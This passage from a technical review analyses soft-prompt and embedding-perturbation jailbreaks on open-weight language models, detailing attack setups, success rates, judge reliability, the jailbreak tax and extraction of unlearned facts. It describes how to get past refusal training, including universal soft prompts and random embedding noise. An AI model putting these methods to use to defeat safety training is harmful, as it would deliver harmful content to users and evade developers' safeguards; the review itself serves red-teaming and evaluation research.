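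Exhaustive search did not always identify the best prompt either. Wenliang and colleagues scored each candidate on a finite sample of target sequences, and for a transformer with prompts of up to ten tokens, the top-scoring prompt was often not the theoretical best. Many prompts had nearly the same loss, so which one scored best could depend on the sample. Choosing a slightly worse prompt has little effect on performance, but the uncertainty makes the text of the chosen prompt hard to interpret.

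### A target that no prefix reached

In another test, each sequence came from one of two coins, with a 20% or an 80% chance of heads, and both coins were equally common. Suppose 12 of the first 20 flips are heads. The 80% coin is then 256 times as likely as the other, so the right prediction for heads on the next flip is 80%. A predictor trained on coins of every bias gives 13/22, or 59%, because it also allows for all the coins in between.

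To do better, the predictor would have to rule out the coins in between while keeping both extremes possible. If it starts with equal probabilities for all biases, any set of flips gives it a distribution with a single peak, and more flips make the peak narrower. So no hard prompt, however long, can leave an ideal predictor with only the two extremes.

The argument doesn't apply to soft prompts, which aren't sequences of flips, but they also failed to reach the optimum. Six trained vectors did better than no prompt, and 25 were only marginally better than six. Retraining all the weights reached the optimum, as did LoRA on the transformer. The network could therefore represent the solution, but the prefixes that gradient descent found did not produce it.

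This limit depends on what the network saw in training. If it had seen only the two coins, a prompt with equal numbers of heads and tails would leave both possible. Genewein and colleagues also construct an artificial predictor that treats its prompt as a program and can be set to any mixture of coins. Nobody can write down the training distribution of a large language model in this way, so it's hard to say which targets the model can't reach.

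A jailbreak is closer to the single coin than to the mixture, because compliance is one behaviour that the pretraining text already contained. However, the Bayesian account describes networks trained only to predict, such as the coin-flip networks, which had no refusal training. It gives no estimate of how much evidence in a prompt would outweigh that training.

### Prefixes for untrained networks

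Genewein and colleagues repeated the experiment on networks with random weights. Six soft vectors brought an untrained transformer close to the optimum both for the two-coin mixture and for coins of every bias. With coins of every bias, it behaved much like the (h + 1)/(n + 2) rule, which requires keeping track of the flips. No other kind of prefix worked. Performance fell quickly beyond the 50 flips used in tuning, and lengthening the soft prompt to 25 vectors made little difference.

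The untrained LSTM barely responded, although the two kinds of network had behaved similarly after training. This suggests that attention makes a random network so easy to steer. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* describes one way this can work. Each prompt vector serves as a stored example, and the attention layer averages the examples' answers, giving the most weight to the examples closest to the query. This construction covers a single query, not a growing sequence of flips, so the network in the experiment may have worked differently.

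With the transformer, a short prefix therefore did more than bring out skills learned in training.

### How many tokens a vector can fix

Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured control over real language models, though not over their refusals. Fort took a random string of tokens as context and another random string as the target, then trained a change to the embeddings of the first few context tokens until the model produced the target exactly. Nothing limited the size of the change, so this amounts to replacing those embeddings with a soft prompt. Each attack ran for 300 training steps. The length of target that Fort could force followed a simple law:

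t<sub>max</sub> = κ f a / n

Here *a* is the number of positions the attacker controls, and *f* is the fraction of the numbers at each position that the attacker may change. The same change has to work for *n* different pairs of context and target. The constant κ, which Fort calls the attack multiplier, is the number of output tokens that one fully controlled position can fix, and it differs between models.

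t<sub>max</sub> is the target length at which the success rate falls to 50%, not a strict maximum. Fort describes this rate in the text as the rate of successful attacks, but in the graph captions as the fraction of target tokens predicted correctly. On the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, 12 combinations of *a*, *f* and *n* all fitted the law, so halving the available dimensions had about the same effect as doubling the number of targets.

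Fort tested eight models with between 33 million and 2.8 billion parameters. In the Pythia family, κ ranged from 24 to 128. Dividing the embedding width by κ gives the number of input dimensions needed to control one output token. Fort summarises this number as 16 to 25, though the measured values for Pythia run from 14.6 to 24.4. Three models from other families needed more dimensions, and Microsoft's Phi-1 needed the most, at 47.9. Phi-1's embeddings are as wide as Pythia-1.4B's, but its κ is only a third as large, so width alone doesn't determine how much a vector controls.

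Suppose κ is 24 and an attacker trains all the numbers in a five-vector prefix. For one request, the law gives 24 × 1 × 5 / 1 = 120 exact tokens. For 100 requests with unrelated targets, it gives 120/100 = 1.2 tokens each. Fixing ten exact tokens for each of the 100 requests would take about 42 vectors. Fort tested at most eight targets at once, so the figures for 100 requests are extrapolations.

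In the smallest Pythia model, separating the trained vectors from the target with up to 100 tokens of random text did not weaken the attack. With about 2,000 tokens between them, one prefix position still controlled roughly eight output tokens.

### The same test with text

Fort also attacked that model, which has 70 million parameters, by replacing tokens. The search tried every token in the vocabulary at the first position, kept the best, and moved on to the next position without going back. Forcing a single target token took about 12 replacements, and forcing four took about 33. On average across the tests, the attacker needed about eight replaced tokens for each output token. When the attacker could set the vectors freely, each position controlled about 24 output tokens, roughly 200 times as many as a replaced token did.

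Fort attributes the difference to how much information each position can hold. An embedding in this model has 512 numbers of 16 bits each, or 512 × 16 = 8,192 bits. (The paper at one point gives the number of possible vectors as 2<sup>2,048</sup>, but the correct figure is 2<sup>8,192</sup>.) A choice among about 50,000 tokens holds only about 16 bits. On this basis, a vector should be about 520 times as powerful as a token, but the measured ratio was 200. Text was therefore more efficient per bit, since controlling one bit of output took about 8 bits of text but 22 bits of vector. Fort finds this unsurprising because the model was trained on tokens, not arbitrary vectors.

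The 200-fold difference combines expressivity and search difficulty, which can be partly separated. Because *a* tokens of text can produce at most *V*<sup>a</sup> outputs, forcing arbitrary targets takes at least one prompt token per target token, however good the search. Better search could at most reduce Fort's eight tokens to one, so expressivity accounts for at least a factor of 24 and poor search for at most a factor of eight. The comparison is per position, and a text attacker can use more positions.

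This split applies to random targets, which carry as much information as a string of tokens can. The models had no refusal training, so the experiment measures how well a prefix can make a model output specific text, not how well it can change whether the model answers or refuses.

### Storing a text in one vector

In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) trained a new vector for each passage of ordinary prose to make a frozen model reproduce that passage. One vector was enough for 1,568 tokens with Llama-3.1-8B. With the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, one vector was enough for 512 tokens and 16 vectors were enough for 7,168, or 14 times as many.

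The limit was also 1,568 tokens for fan fiction published after the model's release, so memorised books don't explain the result. With randomly chosen words, the limit fell to 792 tokens, because the model could no longer predict part of the text without the vector's help. To account for this, the researchers measured how much the vector reduced the model's total cross-entropy on the passage. The reduction was about 4,900 bits for books and 4,500 for random words, almost the same despite the difference in length. The limit therefore depends more on how hard the text is for the model to predict than on how long it is. The 4,900 bits are only about 7% of the 65,536 bits that the vector's 4,096 numbers occupy.

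Fort and Kuratov et al. both tested four of the Pythia models. The table gives the number of tokens that one vector controlled. Fort's κ is in the column for random tokens.

| Model | Embedding width | Random tokens | Random words | Book text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 36 | 65 | 80 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 70 | 72 | 96 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 128 | 139 | 160 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 105 | 141 | 128 |

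The two studies got similar numbers despite using very different procedures. Kuratov and colleagues trained for up to 5,000 steps and required 99% of tokens to be right, while Fort used 300 steps and a 50% threshold. Neither found a clear gain from the 1.4-billion-parameter model to the 2.8-billion-parameter one.

The 99% threshold can hide failures in free generation, because Kuratov and colleagues checked each token with the correct earlier tokens supplied. *Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 1,568-token test on Llama-3.1-8B and found 99.96% accuracy with the correct tokens supplied and 40% without them. The results without them varied so widely that most passages must have come out either almost entirely right or almost entirely wrong. In a related test, the few remaining errors were nearly always in the first two tokens, and they made everything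 after them wrong too. An attacker who trains a prefix to produce an agreeable opening needs those first tokens to be right.

Tarasov and colleagues avoided the problem by adding the target's tokens one at a time and continuing only when the model reproduced everything so far. This gave an average of 1,438 tokens, all correct in free generation, so most of the original capacity claim stands. They also cut models down to their first few layers and retrained them briefly. A vector held 119 tokens with one layer of Qwen3-8B, 625 with eight layers and 774 with all 36, so capacity depends on the model that decodes the vector as well as on the vector.

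In *Exploring the Hidden Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025) got frozen models to output many correct tokens in a single pass, without feeding each one back in. The trained vectors can therefore specify the text even when the model has no earlier tokens to continue from.

Many different vectors work for a given passage. Kuratov and colleagues started training from different random points and got solutions that were often no more alike than vectors for different passages. Every straight line between two solutions passed through vectors that made errors. A gradient search doesn't have to find one particular point, which may help explain why it succeeds so often.

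A prefix with this much control can also make the model worse at other tasks. Tarasov and colleagues placed a trained vector in front of questions from HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible of four continuations. The accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 62% to 41%, even though the model still had the full text of each question. On a test that required written answers, accuracy fell almost to zero, while a random vector did little harm. A jailbreak that damaged the model this much would get past the refusal but produce a useless answer. However, these vectors were trained to make the model reproduce whole passages, and an attack that only has to produce the opening of an answer may do less damage.

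### Why a jailbreak needs far less control

Because safety training is shallow, as Qi and colleagues described, an attacker needs to control only the opening of the reply, which is much easier to produce than random text. The three-token target in the invented example, with a loss of 5.52, takes about 8 bits to specify, whereas three random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 take about 47. If refusal training made the opening a billion times less likely, the attacker would need only 30 more bits. One vector supplied about 400 bits even in Pythia-160M.

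A universal attack has a similar advantage. Fort's law divides the available control by *n* because the targets are unrelated. Compliant replies open in nearly the same way, except that each restates its request, which the model can copy from its input. A single change towards compliance could therefore work for all 100 requests in the earlier example, even though five vectors could fix only about one arbitrary token for each.

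The opening alone may not be enough. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) examined jailbreaks in which the attacker writes the start of the reply. The researchers restored the model's internal signal that the request was harmful, at chosen positions in the response. Restoring it over the first half brought back refusal as effectively as restoring it throughout, but restoring it at the first token alone recovered only 9%. The part of the reply that matters is early and longer than one token, but controlling it still takes far less than fixing every word.

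By the same arithmetic, even short text prompts are numerous enough for the example. A token from a vocabulary of 32,000 carries 15 bits, so three tokens carry 45 bits, more than the 38 the example requires. Vectors had a large advantage in Fort's experiment because the targets used up all the information a text prompt can hold, which a jailbreak target doesn't do. But having enough prompts doesn't guarantee that any of them works, because a safety-trained model may respond to nearly all of them with the same refusal.

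## Attacks on safety-trained chat models

Schwinn and colleagues ran the founding experiments on soft prompts as jailbreaks. They attacked Llama-2-7B-Chat, Vicuna-7B, Mistral-7B and two models that another team had trained with circuit breaking, a defence meant to withstand such attacks. They used requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests with its own judge model. With a separate soft prompt for each request, the attack succeeded on 100% of requests for all five models and for Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has about ten times as many weights as the others. The Mistral result is weak evidence because the researchers list the base version, which had no refusal training.

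### How the attack ran

The attack started with the embeddings of a row of exclamation marks and ran for 200 training steps of size 0.001. Every ten steps, the model generated 100 tokens and the judge classified them. The agreeable opening appeared after nine steps on average. An attack took 1.1 to 1.4 seconds, while the fastest text attack in the study took over 200 seconds.

The two models with circuit breaking needed 2,000 steps and a different starting point for the prefix. Starting from one repeated character often made the model reply with a string of that character, so the researchers used a short English passage that told the model to follow instructions and presented the user as a safety researcher. That passage is itself a handwritten jailbreak attempt, so these two results reflect the effects of both the text and the training.

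For the universal attack, Schwinn and colleagues trained one soft prompt on half of the HarmBench requests and tested it on the other half. It succeeded on 91.6% of the unseen requests for Llama-2, 97.5% for the Mistral model with circuit breaking and 96.25% for the Llama-3 model with circuit breaking. One soft prompt can therefore shift a model towards compliance in general, as the similarity of compliant openings would suggest. Because of the different starting text and the extra steps, the higher rates for the defended models don't show that they were easier to attack than Llama-2.

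An earlier version of the paper used 520 requests and keyword matching. Oddly, some attacks on the Llama models in that version succeeded more often on unseen requests when trained on a quarter of the requests instead of half. Schwinn and colleagues attribute this to the smaller number of training steps, which fits their finding that the final vectors did worse than earlier ones.

Rounding the trained vectors to their nearest tokens did not produce working text, but such text existed for many of the requests tested. The researchers found it without searching the vocabulary token by token. They asked Llama-2, while it was under a universal attack, to write text jailbreaks for unseen requests, and reached a success rate of 43.6% with 200 attempts per request. Without the soft prompt, the model generally declined to write any.

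### What the 100% includes

The 100% figure counts an attack as successful if it succeeds at any of the 20 checks. In the earlier version, counting only the first agreeable opening lowered the rate for Llama-2 to 68.5% but made little difference for the other models.

According to the appendix, the 100 judged tokens came after the request, the soft prompt and the agreeable target opening, so the model only had to continue from that opening. Qi and colleagues found that a supplied opening can work without any trained vectors, which means it may account for some of the 100%. Supplying the same opening after untrained vectors would show how much.

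There is some evidence that the vectors also contributed. The nine-step average shows that they could make the model produce the opening. In a universal attack on Llama-2, Schwinn and colleagues also found more toxic replies at lower values of the training loss. However, their graph shows the number of toxic replies at each loss, not the proportion, so the pattern could arise just because more steps had a low loss.

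### The comparison with fine-tuning

To compare soft prompts with fine-tuning, Schwinn and colleagues trained Llama-2 with QLoRA, a version of LoRA that works on a compressed copy of the weights. They used 100 harmful conversations that Anthropic had collected while testing its own models. After 50 steps, the fine-tuned model complied with 88.8% of the test requests. A universal soft prompt matched that rate after nine steps and reached 91.6% after 20.

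The earlier version gives different figures for the soft prompt, which reached 88.8% after 30 steps and 93.6% after 90. The fine-tuning figure is 88.8% in both versions, although the researchers had changed the requests, the split between training and test requests, and the scoring method. The match could be a coincidence, but if the final version reused the old figure, it compares results from two different tests.

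The comparison also favours the soft prompt because its training requests came from the same collection as the test requests, while the fine-tuning data came from elsewhere. A training step also takes a different amount of computation in each method. A lead of about three percentage points is too small to outweigh these differences. The memory saving is more plausible, since the soft prompt doesn't change the model's weights, but its size is unclear because Schwinn and colleagues write "significantly less memory" followed by "25%", which could mean a quarter of the memory or a quarter less.

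The soft prompt has one clear practical advantage. It needs only requests and agreeable openings, whereas fine-tuning needs examples of harmful answers.

### Fluent, toxic and harmful replies

Vectors that correspond to no real token might make a model produce nonsense, so Schwinn and colleagues also measured the replies' toxicity, using a classifier that scores it from 0 to 1, and their perplexity, which is low when a language model assigns a text high probability. Perplexity fell under attack for every model, so the replies were at least not random strings. Toxicity rose significantly for Llama-2 and Mistral but not for Vicuna, although the judge had counted every attack on Vicuna as a success.

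Neither predictability nor the toxicity score shows whether an answer is correct or useful. A reply that repeats one phrase is very predictable, and so are fluent instructions that wouldn't work. The toxicity classifier detects explicit language and often missed subtler harm, and dangerous technical advice can be politely worded. Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check whether the answers were correct.

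Later work that judged the content of the replies found much lower success rates. Li and colleagues reran the soft prompt attack on HarmBench and on AdvBench, the set of 520 requests from Zou and colleagues. They counted a reply as harmful only if GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both classified it as harmful. The table gives success rates as percentages.

| Model | AdvBench, keywords | AdvBench, judges | HarmBench, keywords | HarmBench, judges |
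|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 69.8 | 46.2 | 80.0 | 33.4 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 40.6 | 49.2 | 66.6 | 39.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 18.9 | 18.3 | 47.2 | 24.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 82.7 | 18.1 | 92.2 | 16.9 |

These rates are far below 100%, but the test was also harder. Li and colleagues judged one final reply per request, and the model had to produce the opening of that reply itself. They also compared soft prompts with their own method, which they had more reason to tune. The lower rates are a better guide to what one finished soft prompt does, while the 100% figure is a better guide to what an attacker can get by reading many replies.

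Across all models and both sets of requests, 32.7% of the soft prompt replies passed the keyword test although both judges rated them safe. Li and colleagues read such replies from all the attacks they tested and found several kinds of failure. Some replies repeated a short string hundreds of times. Others refused in Chinese, which an English keyword list can't detect, or turned a request for code into a film script. One reply to a request for a weapon listed flour, salt and baking powder as the materials.

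Li and colleagues' method, which trains the embeddings of the request itself, scored between 72% and 79% on AdvBench according to the same judges. Part of its lead over soft prompts probably comes from extra attempts, since it gives each request up to four rounds of training with different target openings, while soft prompts got one. After a single round, it scored lower than soft prompts on three of the four models, though only keyword-based scores are available for that stage.

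### How far to trust the judges

The lower figures depend on the judges, which make mistakes in both directions. Gao compared automated verdicts with human ones on 596 replies. A dedicated safety classifier caught 97.4% of the harmful replies, but 16.5% of the replies it flagged were harmless. Three general chat models produced fewer false positives but missed far more harmful replies. The best caught 65% of them and the worst 6%. A classifier is therefore likely to overstate an attack's success, while a chat model may badly understate it.

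Schwinn's group later audited judges too, in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026). They attacked four open models with text and collected 6,642 replies that an automated judge had flagged as harmful. People agreed in only 1,437 cases, or 22%. The researchers then tested four other judges, including the HarmBench classifier, on a balanced selection of these replies. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. This result understates their accuracy in ordinary use, because the first judge had already removed the obvious refusals. But an attack that generates many replies and keeps any that the judge flags makes a similar selection, and the audit found that much of the apparent success of such attacks came from false positives. The audit did not include soft prompts, but counting an attack as successful if it succeeds at any of 20 steps carries the same risk.

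Even the human labels measured only whether the model tried to comply. The labellers counted a reply as harmful even if its instructions would have failed in practice. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) used a stricter scheme, in which a judge model also rates the answer's correctness and specificity from 1 to 5. Quality is the right thing to measure, but the judge has to know the subject well enough to assess it.

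### Do jailbroken models still give correct answers?

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided that problem by using questions with known answers. They made models refuse harmless subjects, such as school mathematics, either by instruction or by fine-tuning. Then they jailbroke the models and marked the answers. The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that the attack destroys:

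tax = (accuracy before − accuracy under attack) / accuracy before

Accuracy under attack covers only the questions that the model agreed to answer, so the tax measures quality separately from the success rate.

Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 93.9% of a set of school mathematics problems. PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request, cut that accuracy by 91%, to about 8%. Fine-tuning the model or placing many example conversations before the question reduced accuracy very little. Since some attacks recovered nearly all of the original ability, refusal training had not destroyed it. An attack's success rate did not predict how much accuracy was lost, and larger models did not lose less.

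Jailbreaks also reduced accuracy when the refusals came from a developer's own training. Nikolić and colleagues reworded mathematics problems to mention weapons or drugs, and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused most of them. PAIR and a related attack got answers in over 99% of cases, but accuracy was up to 26% lower than on problems reworded to mention unicorns and potions.

The experiments that measured the jailbreak tax, the accuracy a model loses when it is jailbroken, did not include soft prompts. The attacks with the highest tax rewrote the request, which a soft prompt leaves intact, so its tax might be low. But the vectors that Tarasov and colleagues trained to reproduce whole passages made a model much worse at answering questions. Schwinn and colleagues checked whether answers were correct when they used soft prompts on unlearned models, and they recovered some true facts, but these were short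 facts rather than long instructions. A direct test would be to train a soft prompt against a model that refuses mathematics and then mark the answers.

### Random noise instead of training

Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations*, tried an attack with no training of vectors. Their method, called Perturbed Embedding Vectors (PEV), adds a random number to every number in the prompt's embeddings:

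e′ᵢ = eᵢ + zᵢ

Here eᵢ is the embedding of token *i*, and each number in zᵢ comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The model then generates a reply as usual. If the reply isn't harmful, the attacker draws new noise and tries again.

The team chose σ separately for each model by trying several values on a small sample of requests. The model still refused when there was too little noise and tended to produce nonsense when there was too much. They tested 100 requests from JailbreakBench, another public collection, on six models with between 1.5 and 9 billion weights. A request counted as broken if any run gave a harmful reply. The table gives the percentage of requests broken within 20 runs, the average number of runs before the first success with noise, and the length of the noise relative to the embeddings.

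| Model | No attack | Trained soft prompt | Noise | Runs to first success | Relative length of noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 58 | 100 | 1.8 | 2.06 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13 | 95 | 93 | 9.0 | 0.99 |
| Phi-4-mini | 16 | 75 | 100 | 1.7 | 0.39 |
| GLM-4-9B | 56 | 88 | 100 | 1.4 | 2.20 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 97 | 100 | 100 | 1.7 | 0.06 |
| Mistral-7B | 99 | 70 | 100 | 1.6 | 2.40 |

Dubey and colleagues report a 100% success rate on all six models because they allowed up to 160 runs for the last seven requests on Qwen. If each run succeeds with probability *p*, the probability of at least one success in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For *p* = 2%, that is 33% after 20 runs and 96% after 160. The other attacks got only 20 runs, and at 20 runs trained soft prompts did slightly better than noise on Qwen.

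For Llama-3.1-8B, however, the noise itself must have weakened the refusals, because repeated sampling can't explain the result. In 20 runs without noise, the model complied with only eight of the 100 requests. With noise, the first success came after 1.8 runs on average. Phi-4-mini shows nearly the same contrast. SmolLM3 and Mistral show little, because they complied with almost every request in 20 runs without noise.

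False positives are less of a worry here than in the judge audits because the researchers read every reply that Claude Opus 4.6 had classified as harmful. But a reply counted even if it gave only part of what was requested or repeated harmful content in a loop, so the experiment measures how often refusal failed, not how useful the answers were.

The soft prompt figures in this comparison also look unreliable. On Mistral, soft prompts succeeded on 70% of requests, while the plain requests with no attack succeeded 99% of the time. The soft prompts probably damaged the replies, perhaps because of how the team trained the prompts. The paper also reports that two requests resisted every other method on every model, which can't be right if soft prompts succeeded on all 100 requests on SmolLM3. The comparison with no attack is more informative than the ranking of methods.

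### Close to real tokens and far from them

The noise on Llama-3.1-8B was about twice as long as the embeddings, yet the replies still addressed the request. Dubey and colleagues call this remarkable, but a rough calculation makes it less surprising. If each embedding has length 1 and the embeddings of different tokens are at right angles, they are 1.41 apart. The noise has length 2.06, spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, so its size along any single direction is only about 2.06/64 = 0.03. The noisy vector is then 2.06 from its own token and about 2.50 from every other one. Rounding it to the nearest token therefore still recovers the original text, even though the noise is longer than the distance between tokens.

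The model can thus still identify the tokens it received, although its training included no vectors like these. Its refusals become less reliable even though it can still interpret the request. At least part of the weakness therefore lies in how refusal behaves on inputs away from real token embeddings, and finding it doesn't require careful optimisation.

Trained soft prompts may benefit from the same weakness. By Dubey and colleagues' figures, a typical number in a Llama-3.1-8B embedding is about 0.016/2.06 = 0.008. Schwinn and colleagues needed an average of nine steps of 0.001, which can move each number by up to 0.009. On a model of this kind, a soft prompt could leave the neighbourhood of its starting token before the agreeable opening appears. Adding untrained random vectors of the same size after the request would show how much of the effect comes from leaving that neighbourhood.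 PEV doesn't quite do this, because it alters the request itself.

Distance can't be the whole explanation, because training also finds attacks very close to real tokens. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), the attacker trained the embeddings of the request for 500 steps to produce the first 16 tokens of a harmful reply. Without restrictions, this almost always succeeded, whatever defence the model had. The successful vectors had nearly the same length as the originals and a cosine similarity to them close to 1. For the noisy vectors on Llama-3.1-8B, that similarity would be about 0.44. The high cosine similarity is stronger evidence of closeness than Li and colleagues' finding that their vectors round back to the original tokens, since the noisy vectors do that too.

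Small trained changes to a prompt's embeddings can also make replies safer. On five models with between 1 and 20 billion weights, the method in *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) removed nearly all the replies that a safety check had flagged, usually within two steps. The adjusted vectors always rounded back to the original text. Attackers can also skip the embeddings and alter deeper layers. The attack in *Depth Charge* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) alters selected attention heads, and its reported success rate is 14% higher than that of earlier attacks.

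Vectors that round to the same words can produce either a refusal or an answer, and an attacker who can only type can't choose between them. This limits what text can express, but only narrowly, because the attacker can still change the wording.

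## How prefix length changes the result

In experiments, longer soft prompts sometimes do better than shorter ones, sometimes no differently and sometimes much worse. They ought to do at least as well, because each added vector gives the attacker more numbers to adjust (4,096 for Llama-2-7B-Chat).

The results are easier to interpret with separate scores for the training requests and for new ones. A soft prompt that is too short for its task scores badly on both, and adding vectors helps. If extra vectors raise the score on the training requests but lower it on new ones, the soft prompt is overfitting, meaning it has learned details of its training examples instead of something general. If extra vectors lower both scores, either the training went wrong or a low loss doesn't reliably produce the behavior the attacker wants.

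### Jailbreaks with 1, 5 and 20 vectors

In the earlier version of their paper, Schwinn and colleagues tested three prefix lengths on 520 requests and scored the replies by keywords. The table gives the success rates as percentages, with results for the final vectors in the universal rows.

| Attack | 1 vector | 5 vectors | 20 vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, individual, any step | 89.4 | 96.7 | 100 |
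| Llama 2, individual, first agreeable opening | 53.8 | 58.8 | 68.5 |
| Llama 2, universal, training requests | 79.4 | 88.5 | 95.6 |
| Llama 2, universal, new requests (trained on half) | 90.8 | 67.3 | 79.6 |
| Llama 2, universal, new requests (trained on a quarter) | 89.7 | 89.0 | 66.9 |
| Vicuna, universal, training requests | 85.4 | 87.1 | 71.2 |
| Vicuna, universal, new requests (trained on half) | 93.8 | 92.7 | 83.8 |
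| Vicuna, universal, new requests (trained on a quarter) | 83.8 | 85.9 | 85.1 |

Individual attacks on Llama 2 improved steadily as the prefix got longer. On the other models, one vector already succeeded on more than 93% of requests, which left little room for improvement. On Mistral, the universal attack scored 97.7% at every length, or 508 of the 520 requests. The paper lists 12 requests that never succeeded, all containing the letters "legal". The keyword test may have counted any reply that repeated those letters as a failure, in which case adding vectors could not have raised the score.

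The universal attack on Llama 2 shows signs of overfitting. When the attack trained on a quarter of the data (130 requests), going from 1 vector to 20 raised success by 16 points on the training requests but lowered it by 23 points on new requests. The 20 vectors contain 81,920 numbers, all fitted to those 130 requests. But when the attack trained on half of the data, five vectors did worst, which doesn't fit a steady increase in overfitting. A single vector also did about ten points better on new requests than on its training requests, the reverse of what overfitting would produce. The smaller training set meant fewer training steps, so the rows differ in training length as well as data.

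Vicuna's drop from 87.1% to 71.2% probably happened because training continued past the point where it helped. A failure to generalise can't explain the drop, because it occurred on the training requests. The share of new requests that succeeded at any step during training supports the first explanation, because it stayed between 97.7% and 100% for every model and length, even with 20 vectors, though the requests didn't necessarily all succeed at the same step.

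The table also gives only one figure for each setting, and universal soft prompts can vary a lot between runs. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) trained 80-vector soft prompts five times on each of eight models and called the training "curiously sensitive to randomness". Some of the differences between lengths in the table may therefore be due to chance.

### Harry Potter questions

Schwinn and colleagues also attacked a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. Changing a trained model so that it no longer gives out certain information is called unlearning. Schwinn's team used 55 test questions and trained the soft prompts to make the model begin its replies with agreeable phrases that did not contain the answers. Without an attack, the original model answered 34.5% of the questions correctly and the unlearned model 3.6%.

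The next table gives the percentage of questions for which the correct answer appeared at one or more of 100 training steps. The "all layers" rows also count answers decoded from the model's intermediate layers.

| Attack | Output | 1 vector | 5 vectors | 20 vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | Last layer | 20.0 | 16.4 | 14.5 |
| Individual | All layers | 25.5 | 21.8 | 20.0 |
| Universal | Last layer | 25.5 | 25.5 | 16.4 |
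| Universal | All layers | 30.9 | 30.9 | 25.5 |
| Universal, new questions | Last layer | 23.8 | 9.5 | 7.1 |
| Universal, new questions | All layers | 28.6 | 16.7 | 16.7 |

In every row, twenty vectors did worse than one, but the numbers of questions are small. For individual attacks read from the last layer, correct answers fell from 11 to 8. The largest drop was on new questions, from about 10 of 42 to 3.

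Schwinn and colleagues conclude that the attacks overfit their objective. An individual attack doesn't have to generalise to other questions, so overfitting here must mean that the vectors become very good at producing the opening but spoil the rest of the reply. One attacked reply opened as intended, then repeatedly gave an emoji as the name of the three-headed dog before giving "Fluffy". Universal attacks did better than individual ones at every length, which fits this explanation, because vectors that have to work for many questions can't specialise in the opening of one.

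A second unlearning test, TOFU, used invented facts and scored answers by their word overlap with the correct ones. Prefix length made little difference. Going from 1 vector to 20 raised all four scores on the training questions by 0.01 to 0.02 and lowered all four on new questions by 0.01 to 0.03. The scores were 0.26 and 0.28 without an attack and around 0.5 with one, so nearly all of the gain came from the first vector.

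### Length as a measure of how far away a behaviour is

Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, uses the number of vectors to measure how accessible a behaviour is in a model. The conditional distance is the fewest vectors that bring the loss down to a chosen threshold:

C(M, D, T) = min { n : L(M, D, n) ≤ T }

Here *M* is the frozen model, *D* is the data that defines the task, *T* is the threshold and L(M, D, n) is the loss after training *n* vectors. A behaviour that needs only one vector is close to what the model already does. If no number of vectors is enough, it may be impossible to produce the behaviour through the model's input.

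In one task, Nordby placed a soft prompt in the middle of ordinary text and trained it to make the model drop the text and repeat a fixed phrase. The table shows the results for Pythia-70M and a nine-token phrase. The last row gives e<sup>−loss</sup>, a typical probability for each correct token.

| Vectors | 0 | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 13.3 | 6.42 | 2.37 | 1.16 | 0.005 |
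| Probability per token | 0.0002% | 0.16% | 9% | 31% | 99.5% |

With a threshold of 2, the conditional distance is 16 among the lengths tested, although a length between 5 and 15 might also have been enough. With a threshold of 0.01, it is 64. Because the result depends so much on the threshold, Nordby mostly looks for saturation instead, the point where one more vector improves the loss by no more than a small amount ε. The printed formula reverses the subtraction and should read L(n) − L(n+1) ≤ ε.

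The distance also depends on how well the training worked. With 64 vectors, the loss was 0.32 for a five-token phrase but 0.005 for a nine-token one, which Nordby attributes to unstable training. Fort found that a single vector in the same model can determine about 24 output tokens, so capacity alone shouldn't make nine tokens require 64 vectors. But Fort trained each vector for one context, while Nordby's soft prompts had to work after many different texts and got only 512 training steps. Nordby's training procedure therefore needed 64 vectors, but a smaller set found another way might also work.

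In the experiment closest to a jailbreak, Nordby tried to return a chat model to plain text prediction by training soft prompts on web text. The experiment used the 1.1-billion-parameter model TinyLlama in two versions, one from before chat training and one from after.

| Vectors | 0 | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss before chat training | 2.3097 | 2.3423 | 2.2916 | 2.2863 | 2.2848 |
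| Loss after chat training | 2.3342 | 2.3535 | 2.3071 | 2.2958 | 2.2935 |
| Difference | 0.0245 | 0.0112 | 0.0155 | 0.0095 | 0.0087 |

With four vectors, the chat model predicted web text better than the original model did with none. But part of that gain came from adapting to this particular collection of text, which helped the original model too. The difference between the two models is a fairer measure, and 64 vectors removed nearly two thirds of it. The chat model still tended to produce dialogues, though Nordby found it far more willing to engage in questionable behaviour as the assistant. The loss is only weak evidence about jailbreaks, because it is an average over web text that contained few conversations and is therefore a poor measure of refusal.

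Longer soft prompts sometimes did worse here as well. On a task that involved finding a path across a small board, Pythia-410M had a loss of 0.544 with 16 vectors and 0.588 with 64. Nordby doubts that this is overfitting. No training run completed a full pass through its data, and in most runs on the larger models the loss was still falling when training stopped. On chess games, Pythia-160M's loss kept falling as the prompt grew to 1,024 vectors, but the model struggled to produce legal moves, so the extra vectors may have taught it little more than the notation.

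### Storing text and recovering memorised text

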